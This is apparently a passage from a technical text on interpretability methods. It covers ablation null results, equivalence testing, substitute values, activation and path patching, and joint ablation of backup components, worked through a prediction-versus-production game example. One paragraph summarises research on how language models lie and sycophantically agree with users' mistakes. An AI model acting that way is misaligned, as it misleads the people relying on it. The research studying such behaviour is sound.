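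Suppose that networks with shared machinery are of two kinds. Robust ones give a null result for 95 percent of the heads they use, and fragile ones for 10 percent. If about 71 percent are robust, the overall probability of one null result for these networks is still 0.70. Ten null results virtually rule out a fragile network, but a robust network with shared machinery produces them just as often as a network with separate machinery. The probability of separate machinery therefore rises only from 0.576 after one null result to 0.586 after ten, and more ablations of the same kind cannot raise it further.

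Testing more prompts would not help either, because it reduces noise without making the network less robust. Testing other networks would help somewhat, though networks with similar designs and training may well be robust in similar ways.

### Losses that a measure does not show

A performance measure can hide a real loss. In the constructed game, if the logit of "blue" exceeds that of "red" by m, the probability of "blue" rather than "red" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose an ablation reduces this lead from 5 to 3. The network still answers "blue", so accuracy does not change. The probability of "blue" falls only from 0.993 to 0.953, even though the lead has shrunk by two fifths.

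Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied this problem in GPT-2-small with two tasks, completing a repeated sequence of four words and adding two numbers. The intact model got 99.5 percent of the sequences right and none of the sums. No ablation could therefore lower its accuracy on the sums, and only an ablation strong enough to change an answer could lower its accuracy on the sequences.

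Huang instead measured the log-probability of the correct continuation. On new prompts, ablating one of the five heads that mattered most for the sequences lowered it by 0.412 nats on average. The same ablations lowered it by about 0.27 nats on the sums. If Huang had measured only accuracy, any loss on the sequences would have looked like a single dissociation. The log-probabilities gave only weak evidence that the heads matter more to sequences than to sums. In a larger rerun, about 27 percent of random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference between the tasks.

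A mistake in the code can also produce a null result. Huang found a program that was supposed to zero one head but instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads together. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Someone using this program might report a null result for a head that was still working.

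Even a correctly programmed ablation may fail to remove the information it targets. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of digits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. A probe could read the answer from a layer, but deleting the direction the probe used reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent on this task and a similar one. A new probe, trained after the deletion, read the answer as well as the first one had, so the information was also present in other directions. The small drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the networks did not use the information.

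Jiang then kept deleting directions until new probes failed or the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions. In nine of ten combinations of task and network type, the networks lost between 78 and 98 percent of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9 percent. The earlier null results had come from incomplete ablation, and training one new probe was enough to reveal that it was incomplete.

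Averages can also hide effects. If an ablation raises the lead by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. This is especially likely when a researcher compares prediction with production, because she balances the positions so that a general push towards red doesn't favour either task. She should therefore also report the average absolute change, or the average for each kind of position.

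Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablations support claims about how an edit affects a measure over a particular set of prompts. A different set may give a different result. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), rephrasing the same input can substantially change which circuit a search finds, and how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour varies sharply between samples.

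### How to test for no effect

Suppose the researcher tests X on 100 production prompts. The ablation turns six right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 8.2. The loss is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 8 points, so she cannot claim that the ablation had no effect.

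Concluding from a non-significant result that there is no effect is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

Both papers recommend an *equivalence test*. The researcher first decides on the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. She then tests two hypotheses, that the true loss is at least 5 points and that the true gain is at least 5 points. If she rejects both at the 5 percent level, she can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −5 and 5.

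With 100 prompts, that interval runs from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 7.2, so the result is inconclusive. If she tests 2,000 prompts and answers change at the same rates, the interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.2, and she can claim equivalence. The loss is also statistically significant, but it is smaller than the smallest effect she decided would matter.

Narrow equivalence bounds require large samples. Lakens calculates that, if there is no effect, a researcher comparing two independent groups needs about 70 observations in each for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within half a standard deviation, and 1,713 in each for a tenth of a standard deviation. Running the same prompts with and without the ablation halves the second figure to about 857 prompts, which are seldom difficult to run on a language model.

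Choosing the bounds is harder. In a dissociation study, they should be small compared with the loss that the same ablation causes in the other task. If ablating X lowers prediction by 40 points, a bound of 5 points for production is reasonable. If it lowers prediction by only 6, the same bound would allow a nearly equal loss in production. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids fixing a bound in advance by reporting the tightest one the data support. In the example with 2,000 prompts, that would be about 3.2 points.

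Thousands of prompts can establish equivalence for one network, but a claim about networks in general needs a sample of networks. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), for example, compares two kinds of probe across ten models and treats each model's average difference as one observation.

A successful equivalence test supports only the first of the four claims. Production may have stayed within the bounds because it never used X or because something else compensated for its loss, and a narrower interval doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

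### The best constant substitute

Whether a result counts as null can also depend on what replaces X's output. Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should reflect the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. Their method, *optimal ablation*, therefore uses the least harmful constant,

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

where M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M_a(x) is its output when the component's value is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. They find a* by starting from the component's average value and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

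No substitute that ignores the prompt can produce a smaller average loss than a*, the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling draws a different value each time, so its loss is an average of the losses from many constants, none of which does better than a*.

At the ratios that Li and Janson found for the median component in GPT-2-small, a head with a loss of 0.010 under optimal ablation would have a loss of 0.030 under mean ablation, 0.056 under resampling and 0.090 under zero ablation. A researcher who ignores losses below 0.05 would therefore report a null result with optimal or mean ablation and an effect with resampling or zero ablation.

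Li and Janson also compared how each method ranks the components against the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the substitute value from a nearly identical prompt that lacks only the relevant information. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Besides exaggerating losses, zero ablation therefore changes which components appear to matter most.

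Optimal ablation makes a loss easier to interpret because less of it comes from false information. As with mean ablation, though, the researcher has to fit the constant to a mixture of both requests. Otherwise, the constant may still indicate which task the network should perform.

Later studies also found that results depend on the substitute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits seemed slightly specialised for the group of inputs researchers had extracted them from. This apparent specialisation was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing both the substitute and the way of averaging over prompts produced a nearly unrelated circuit, with an overlap of 0.086 on a scale where 1 means identical.

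*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons that help to detect machine-written text. For five of the six text generators studied, replacing these neurons' values with their means lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, about as little as doing the same to random neurons. But copying in values from other texts showed that the neurons were partly necessary. The researchers therefore treat their null results as a lower bound on the neurons' importance.

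### Losses in both tasks

Even if null results are weak evidence for separate machinery, a loss in both tasks isn't necessarily strong evidence for shared machinery, because an ablation can harm both tasks by giving later layers activations they never receive in normal use.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that later computation may rely on a large, nearly constant value as a fixed offset. Zeroing that value then increases the loss considerably, while replacing it with its mean does little harm.

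Suppose head X carries information that only prediction uses, but also adds a large constant to the stream that both tasks read. With invented scores, where 0 is guessing, the researcher might find this:

| Substitute for X's output | Action prediction | Action production |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 90 | 90 |
| Zeros | 5 | 10 |
| Mean over both kinds of request | 8 | 90 |

Production relies on X only for the constant, and does just as well when she supplies the constant herself. X gives it no information about the game. From the zero ablation alone, she would conclude that both tasks use X, which is true of production only in this trivial sense.

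The mean is not always a normal value either. Suppose a head writes +4 when the other player has just picked red and −4 when they have just picked blue. If both picks are equally common, the head's mean is 0, a value it never writes. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled method, because each substitute is a value the component does produce.

Even so, a normal value for one component may not fit the values of the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the network's activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one prompt gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from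 the centre, or 41 percent farther out than the farthest normal activation.

An abnormal activation may be harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which it is abnormal, or it may cause harm only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues built a small network that, with one activation altered, still gave the expected answer when a context variable was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the network gave a different answer, one that values in that range would not normally produce. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would have recorded a null result.

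Larger ablations are more likely to cause general damage. Jiang deleted 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer in a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, and the model lost 59 percent of its accuracy above chance. An ablation of that size could make almost any two tasks look as if they relied on the same mechanisms. The choice of replacement values also matters more when the ablation is larger. When Li and Janson kept only 1,000 connections in GPT-2-small, replacing the rest with the best constants gave a loss 62 percent lower than using means and 88 percent lower than resampling.

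A loss in both tasks is better evidence of sharing if it persists with several substitutes and is larger than the loss from random ablations of the same size. The researcher can also add a third task unrelated to the game, such as repeating a word. If ablating X ruins that task too, the ablation probably caused general damage or removed something most tasks need.

### When a null result is strong

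Dismissing null results altogether would be a mistake, because a null result is what a researcher should expect if production does not use X. Someone who attributed every null result to a hidden backup could never accept evidence that two tasks are separate. A better response is to lower q, the probability of a null result if the machinery is shared.

A *positive control* is a case where the same method should find an effect. Suppose X has a large direct effect on prediction, and ablating it lowers prediction by about that much on the same game positions. Then the ablation evidently works, and the measure can detect a loss of that size. If X's direct effect on production is close to zero in the intact network, the null result can't be explained by later components making up for the loss of a large direct contribution. But a small direct effect is not enough on its own to rule out a role in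 production, because X might still influence production through later components, as the early head E does in the earlier example.

The researcher should also use a sensitive measure, such as the lead in logits, and an equivalence test with narrow bounds. If she knows which heads take over when X is missing, she can ablate them too. Production may get worse simply because it depends on those heads even when X is intact, so she should compare the drop in performance from ablating the backups alone with the drop from ablating them together with X. If the two drops are the same, these backups cannot explain the null result. With these precautions, q might fall from 0.70 to 0.10, or even to 0.02. At 0.02, the probability of separate machinery would rise to 0.98.

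Some published null results come with a positive control. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested a transformer trained on gene activity. Ablating up to 50 of the heads that seemed most closely related to gene regulation caused no significant loss, while ablating random heads did. The measure could therefore detect the effect of removing heads, so the null result is evidence against the supposedly regulatory heads being especially important, although the remaining heads may have compensated.

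Jiang found one null result that held up under a much more thorough ablation. In one network trained on the odd-or-even task, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent, where chance is 50 percent, but the network performed the task as well as before. The network evidently did not need the information in a form such a probe could detect, though the information may have remained in a more complicated form.

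Even strong null results support the fourth claim only indirectly. Suppose production also uses five of the 20 heads that the researcher has identified as important to prediction, and the results for these five are independent, which is the most favourable assumption. If each head has a 70 percent chance of giving a null result in production, she has a 17 percent chance of missing all five. If each has a 10 percent chance, she has a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five. She could then be confident that production does not use all five, but she would still know nothing about the heads that prediction uses but her first search missed.

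## Tests that tell shared from separate machinery better than single ablations

Suppose ablating head X in the constructed game ruins action prediction but leaves action production unchanged. Production may never use X, or something else may have compensated for its loss. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by preventing later components from compensating, by ablating the possible substitutes as well, or by replacing X's output during production with a value it computed during prediction. Each method misses different things, so combining them is more informative than repeating one on more prompts.

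### Freezing the later components

Later components cannot repair a loss if the researcher holds their outputs fixed. To measure X's direct effect in this way, she takes four steps:

1. Run the intact network on a production request and record every component's output and the final scaling factor.
2. Run it again with a substitute for X's output, forcing all later components and the scaling factor to keep their recorded values.
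3. Compare the winning pick's lead in the two runs.
4. Repeat the procedure with a prediction request about the same position.

If both tasks use X directly, the lead falls in both, say by 2.0. If only prediction uses X directly, the lead falls by 2.0 in prediction and stays the same in production. As before, she should use as many positions where "red" is correct as positions where "blue" is correct.

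This test misses components that affect the answer only through later ones. In the four-stage version of the network, the evaluating components act only through C or O, so their direct effects are zero in both tasks. Freezing everything would therefore hide the part of the network where sharing matters most.

*Path patching* solves this by changing a single edge, as in the earlier ablations of that network, and letting the change pass through the later component to the output. If changing what an evaluating component sends to C alters the prediction, and changing what it sends to O alters the network's own move, both tasks use that component. If only the path to C has an effect, the network does not use the component through O to produce its own move.

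*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look identical when all later components can respond. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it.

Neither freezing nor path patching exposes duplicates like heads A and B, because a later block that needs only one of their signals produces the same output when the other is missing. To detect the duplication, the researcher has to ablate both heads at once.

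### Ablating a component together with its backups

In a joint ablation, the researcher ablates X together with components that might back it up. Candidates include later components whose direct effects grow when she ablates X, which may be compensating for it, and components that carry the same information as X in the intact network, which may be duplicates. She measures how much performance drops on both tasks when she ablates X alone, the candidates alone, and all of them together.

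In the invented example below, X directly supplies 2.0 of the lead in prediction. A later head, R, supplies 0.3 in both tasks and adds another 0.4 in prediction when X is missing. The last two columns show two possibilities for production. Either X supplies 2.0 there too and R restores 1.8 of it when X is missing, or production does not use X.

| Ablation | Loss in action prediction | Loss in action production if X is shared | Loss in action production if X is not used |
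|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| X and R | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Joint loss minus the sum of the single losses | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

If production uses X, ablating X and R together causes a far larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. If production does not use X, ablating both causes no more loss than ablating R alone. In GPT-2-small, ablating the name movers and their backups together caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each group alone.

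An excess can also appear when the intact network does not use X. If X comes after R, production might normally rely on R, with X inactive unless R fails. Ablating both would then do more damage than the two single ablations combined. In this case, X's direct effect on production in the intact network would be zero, so the researcher should measure that effect too.

Accuracy can also create a false excess. Suppose the lead is 5, with heads X and R each contributing 3 and the other components subtracting 1 in total. Removing either head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer is still correct, while removing both leaves −1 and makes it wrong. The heads look like backups for each other when measured by accuracy, even though the losses in lead add up.

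If the joint loss does not exceed the sum of the separate losses, the researcher may have missed a third backup. If it does exceed the sum, the larger ablation may have done general damage, which random ablations and an unrelated task can again help reveal. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide that applies neuroscience methods to networks, recommends a larger dissociation table, with several sets of components as rows and several tasks as columns.

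### Copying an activation from prediction into production

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a network into another. By copying from a prediction run into a production run, the researcher can test whether production can use what the network computed for prediction. In the constructed game, she could proceed as follows:

1. Give the network a prediction request about a player who has picked red in every round, so that both the last pick and the expected next pick are red. Record X's output at the end of the prompt.
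2. Give it a production request about the usual alternating player, who has just picked red. The expected next pick is blue, so the network's own move is red.
3. Run the production request again with X's output from the first run, and let the later components respond.

If X carries the expected pick and production uses it, the network will now expect red and pick blue. If production does not use X, the network will still pick red.

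The games have the same last pick, so a network that wins by copying that pick would also stay with red. A network would stay with red too if the patch only carried over the first run's answer, "red". A switch to blue is therefore good evidence that production can use the expected pick, or the pattern the network uses to work it out.

The patch has to come from a position after the two kinds of request diverge. A transformer's attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so the activations before that point are identical for both requests about the same game. Patching those activations could show that production uses the record of the game, but not that it uses anything computed specifically for prediction. Copying the whole residual stream after the last layer would also be uninformative, because it would reproduce the first run's answer.

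A patch from a prediction request about the same alternating game should leave the move unchanged, since the expected pick is already blue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states as a control and testing new families of prompts. To judge the size of the effect, the researcher can compare it with the effect of patching from one production run into another. If the production patch moves the lead by 6 and the prediction patch moves it by 4.5, three quarters of the effect carries over between tasks.

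A failed patch is harder to interpret. X may serve both tasks but encode the expected pick differently in each. Its output may also encode that the request was for a prediction, which could disrupt the production run. Or another head may still supply the original expected pick.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related failure. A readout from activations late in a model's reasoning predicted how decisively the model would choose an action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. The paper warns that this does not rule out that the model uses the information.

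Researchers have also compared tasks by patching within each one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared lying with sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. For each task, the researchers inserted each head's output from a run with the correct answer into a run with a wrong one. In three models with up to eight billion parameters, the 15 most important heads for the two tasks overlapped more than chance would predict. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 15 of two unrelated rankings would have about 0.2 heads in common on average. The effects of patching each head also correlated between the tasks, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.93.

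Those correlations are evidence that the tasks depend on many of the same heads, but a head could carry different information in each task, so its output from one might not work in the other. The stronger test is to patch outputs between tasks, and a chess engine might be a good subject for it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that Leela Chess Zero represents the best move several turns ahead, and that in some positions its output depends on this representation. A researcher could try patching such representations between positions where the engine has to anticipate a reply and positions where it has to choose the same move itself.

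### Removing and restoring a component

The patch from prediction into production changes the network's predictions. Researchers also use patching to damage a working run or repair a damaged one. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted run into a normal one to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising inserts an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses these terms and stresses that the two tests are not symmetric.

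The difference can reverse a dissociation. In the earlier example, prediction needs the signals from both heads A and B, while production needs only one of them. Suppose neither head writes a signal in the corrupted run.

| Intervention | Action prediction | Action production |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A's signal from the normal run | stops working | keeps working |
| Restore A's signal to the corrupted run | stays broken | works again |

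Removing A affects only prediction, and restoring it affects only production. A researcher who ran just one of these experiments would find a single dissociation, and her choice of experiment would determine which task appeared to use A. If she ran both experiments on both tasks, she would see that A matters to each.

Restoring a component can make it look more important than it is, because its output in the normal run already includes the results of earlier components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Removing either one's output breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the behaviour back, but restoring the head's output alone does not.

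In the constructed network, the final block F likewise restores both tasks, even if everything before it is separate. So before treating a successful restoration as evidence of shared evaluation, the researcher has to check that the component comes early enough to take part in that evaluation.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

A component may carry many kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activation space. One way to find this direction is *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use.

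Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

x affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it could affect the output.

If the input is 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. She can also patch the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together. The sum of these two units is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, because the patch uses the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to give h₂ a value it never normally takes.

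Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2-small, on the task of naming who receives something. They patched an MLP layer between the heads that determine which name to avoid and the heads that copy the answer. Patching one learned direction in that layer reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7 percent on average, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. By contrast, a direction learned in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7 percent before a similar removal and 127.5 percent after it.

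Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They show that the removal test can also reject a correct explanation. In the simple network, the test splits the direction of h₃ into a part that can affect the output and a part that cannot. Patching only the part that can changes the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so h₃ would fail the test even though it alone determines the network's output.

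They also doubt that the MLP direction shows much, because patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead because several components often share a task, and a component that supplies half of the change may flip few answers on its own. That is a good reason to measure the lead, but it does not show that the intact network uses the MLP direction.

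The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which results are misleading. If a researcher wants to know whether X is normally used for production, a patch that works only by activating a dormant pathway is misleading. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test alone cannot settle the question.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, which requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output the opposite way. In GPT-2-small's MLP layer, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7 percentage points and the whole state had an effect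 of −8, so on this approximation the rest pushed back by about 55 points.

Training tends to select such directions if it keeps rewarding larger effects. On a movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the final state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In six small models, a learned direction had between 2.0 and 4.8 times that effect. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of changing the input rather than to maximise their own effect. Inside the networks, directions trained in the usual way had larger effects than whole-state patches at most sites, and they had effects at some sites where the whole-state patch had no significant effect.

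A researcher could therefore train a direction until patching it from prediction changed the network's own move, which would make the tasks appear to overlap. She can reduce this risk by choosing the direction without using answers from the production task. For example, she could subtract X's average output on prediction requests where the expected pick is red from its average where the expected pick is blue, then test that direction on production requests.

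Averaging does not remove the problem entirely. Grant and colleagues found that patching along such a difference of averages also moved activations away from those that occur naturally. In a seven-billion-parameter model, adding a training penalty to keep patched activations closer to natural ones reduced this departure without making the intervention less accurate. They present the penalty as a first step and note that some departures are harmless. The researcher should also check that the patched value is close to those X normally produces in production.

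### Testing the procedure on networks with known answers

To estimate how often the whole procedure gives the wrong answer, which none of these checks measures, a researcher can test it on networks whose machinery is already known, such as agents with separate predictors and agents that use their own policy to predict others. Ideally, the people running the procedure should not know which kind of network they are testing. The test should also include any search for heads, directions and backups, because much of the error may come from that search.

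Suppose she tests 40 networks of each kind, with these invented results:

| Verdict | 40 networks with shared machinery | 40 networks with separate machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 26 | 2 |
| Separate | 6 | 30 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 8 |

The procedure misclassifies 15 percent of the networks with shared machinery as separate (95 percent confidence interval about 7 to 29 percent) and 5 percent of those with separate machinery as shared. A verdict of "separate" is five times as likely for a separate network as for a shared one (0.75 against 0.15), so it would multiply the odds that the machinery is separate by five.

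Calibrating these tests requires networks correctly labeled as having shared or separate machinery. Two networks with no components in common certainly have separate machinery, but a network with layers common to both tasks may still learn to use different neurons in those layers for each task. A network with hand-written weights is a safer example of sharing. Training a network until patches between tasks succeed would also guarantee some overlap, but using that network to evaluate cross-task patching would be circular.

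The error rates may not apply to a large language model either. A small agent may have few duplicate components and little self-repair, so ablation would work better on it. The researcher should include networks with different amounts of redundancy, for instance by training some with dropout. She can also check the procedure on the language model itself by comparing two wordings of the same prediction request. If the results indicate separate machinery for the two wordings, she should have little confidence in the procedure's result for prediction and production.

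*The Neuroscience Lens* also suggests training a behaviour away and seeing whether the component changes. The researcher could train the constructed network to stop predicting and see whether production gets worse. This training might change shared evaluating components and so harm both tasks. But it could also suppress predictions by changing only C, so intact production would not show that the earlier stages are separate.

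### Dividing a network into other parts

All of these tests require the researcher to decide what counts as a component, and recent work offers alternatives to heads and layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) divides the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method tries to find the fewest pieces needed to produce the model's output.

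The method also requires that removing the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, leave the output nearly unchanged. Testing every combination would be impossible, so it searches for the most harmful ones. In attention layers, it found pieces that span several heads and perform interpretable computations together.

This method could help compare prediction and production, because the researcher could list the pieces each request needs instead of testing whole heads. If either of two duplicates can do the job, the method cannot discard both, since removing both would change the output. But it could keep one for prediction and the other for production, and its penalty on pieces that many inputs need may make this split more likely. The researcher would still have to ablate the duplicates separately and together in both tasks.

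A researcher could also train a weight-sparse transformer on the constructed game and compare the connections that the two tasks use. Training sets most of this model's weights to zero, so each component has few connections and computations are easier to trace. The result might not hold for an ordinary transformer trained on the same games, which could share more or less machinery between the tasks.

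Better components would not guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether explanations of networks are *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence can single out one of them. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that one can also describe the computation of the network that returns x as x − x + x, in which the network copies its input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would swap the roles of the faithful and misleading directions. They add that in their language-model examples, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

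If prediction and production both use head X but read perpendicular directions in its output, they share a head but not a direction. A researcher should therefore specify which kind of part she means and report whether the result changes for another kind.

### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the researcher used sensitive measures, new prompts and suitable controls. "Backups" means the ones she has identified.

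| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ablating X harms prediction but not production | Prediction depends on X, and production can manage without it |
| With later components frozen, replacing X's output lowers the lead in both tasks | X contributes directly to both answers in the intact network |
| With later components frozen, replacing X's output lowers the lead only in prediction | Production does not use X directly but may use it through later components |
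| In production, ablating X and its backups does more damage than the single ablations combined, and X has a direct effect in the intact network | Production uses X, and the backups hide part of its loss |
| The joint ablation shows the same excess, but X has no direct effect on production | X can support production, but the intact network may not use it |
| X's whole output from a prediction run changes the network's own move as expected | Production can use information that X carries during prediction |
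| The same patch works, and ablating X with its backups harms both tasks more than ablating the backups alone | X is probably shared machinery for these prompts |
| A learned direction changes the move, but X's whole output does not | A researcher can influence production through X, but the intact network may not work this way |
| Patching X works within each task but not between them | The tasks do not use X's output interchangeably, though both may use X |
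| Every test finds that X matters to prediction and none finds that it matters to production, and the procedure rarely misses sharing in known networks | Production probably does not use X, but the tasks may share other components |
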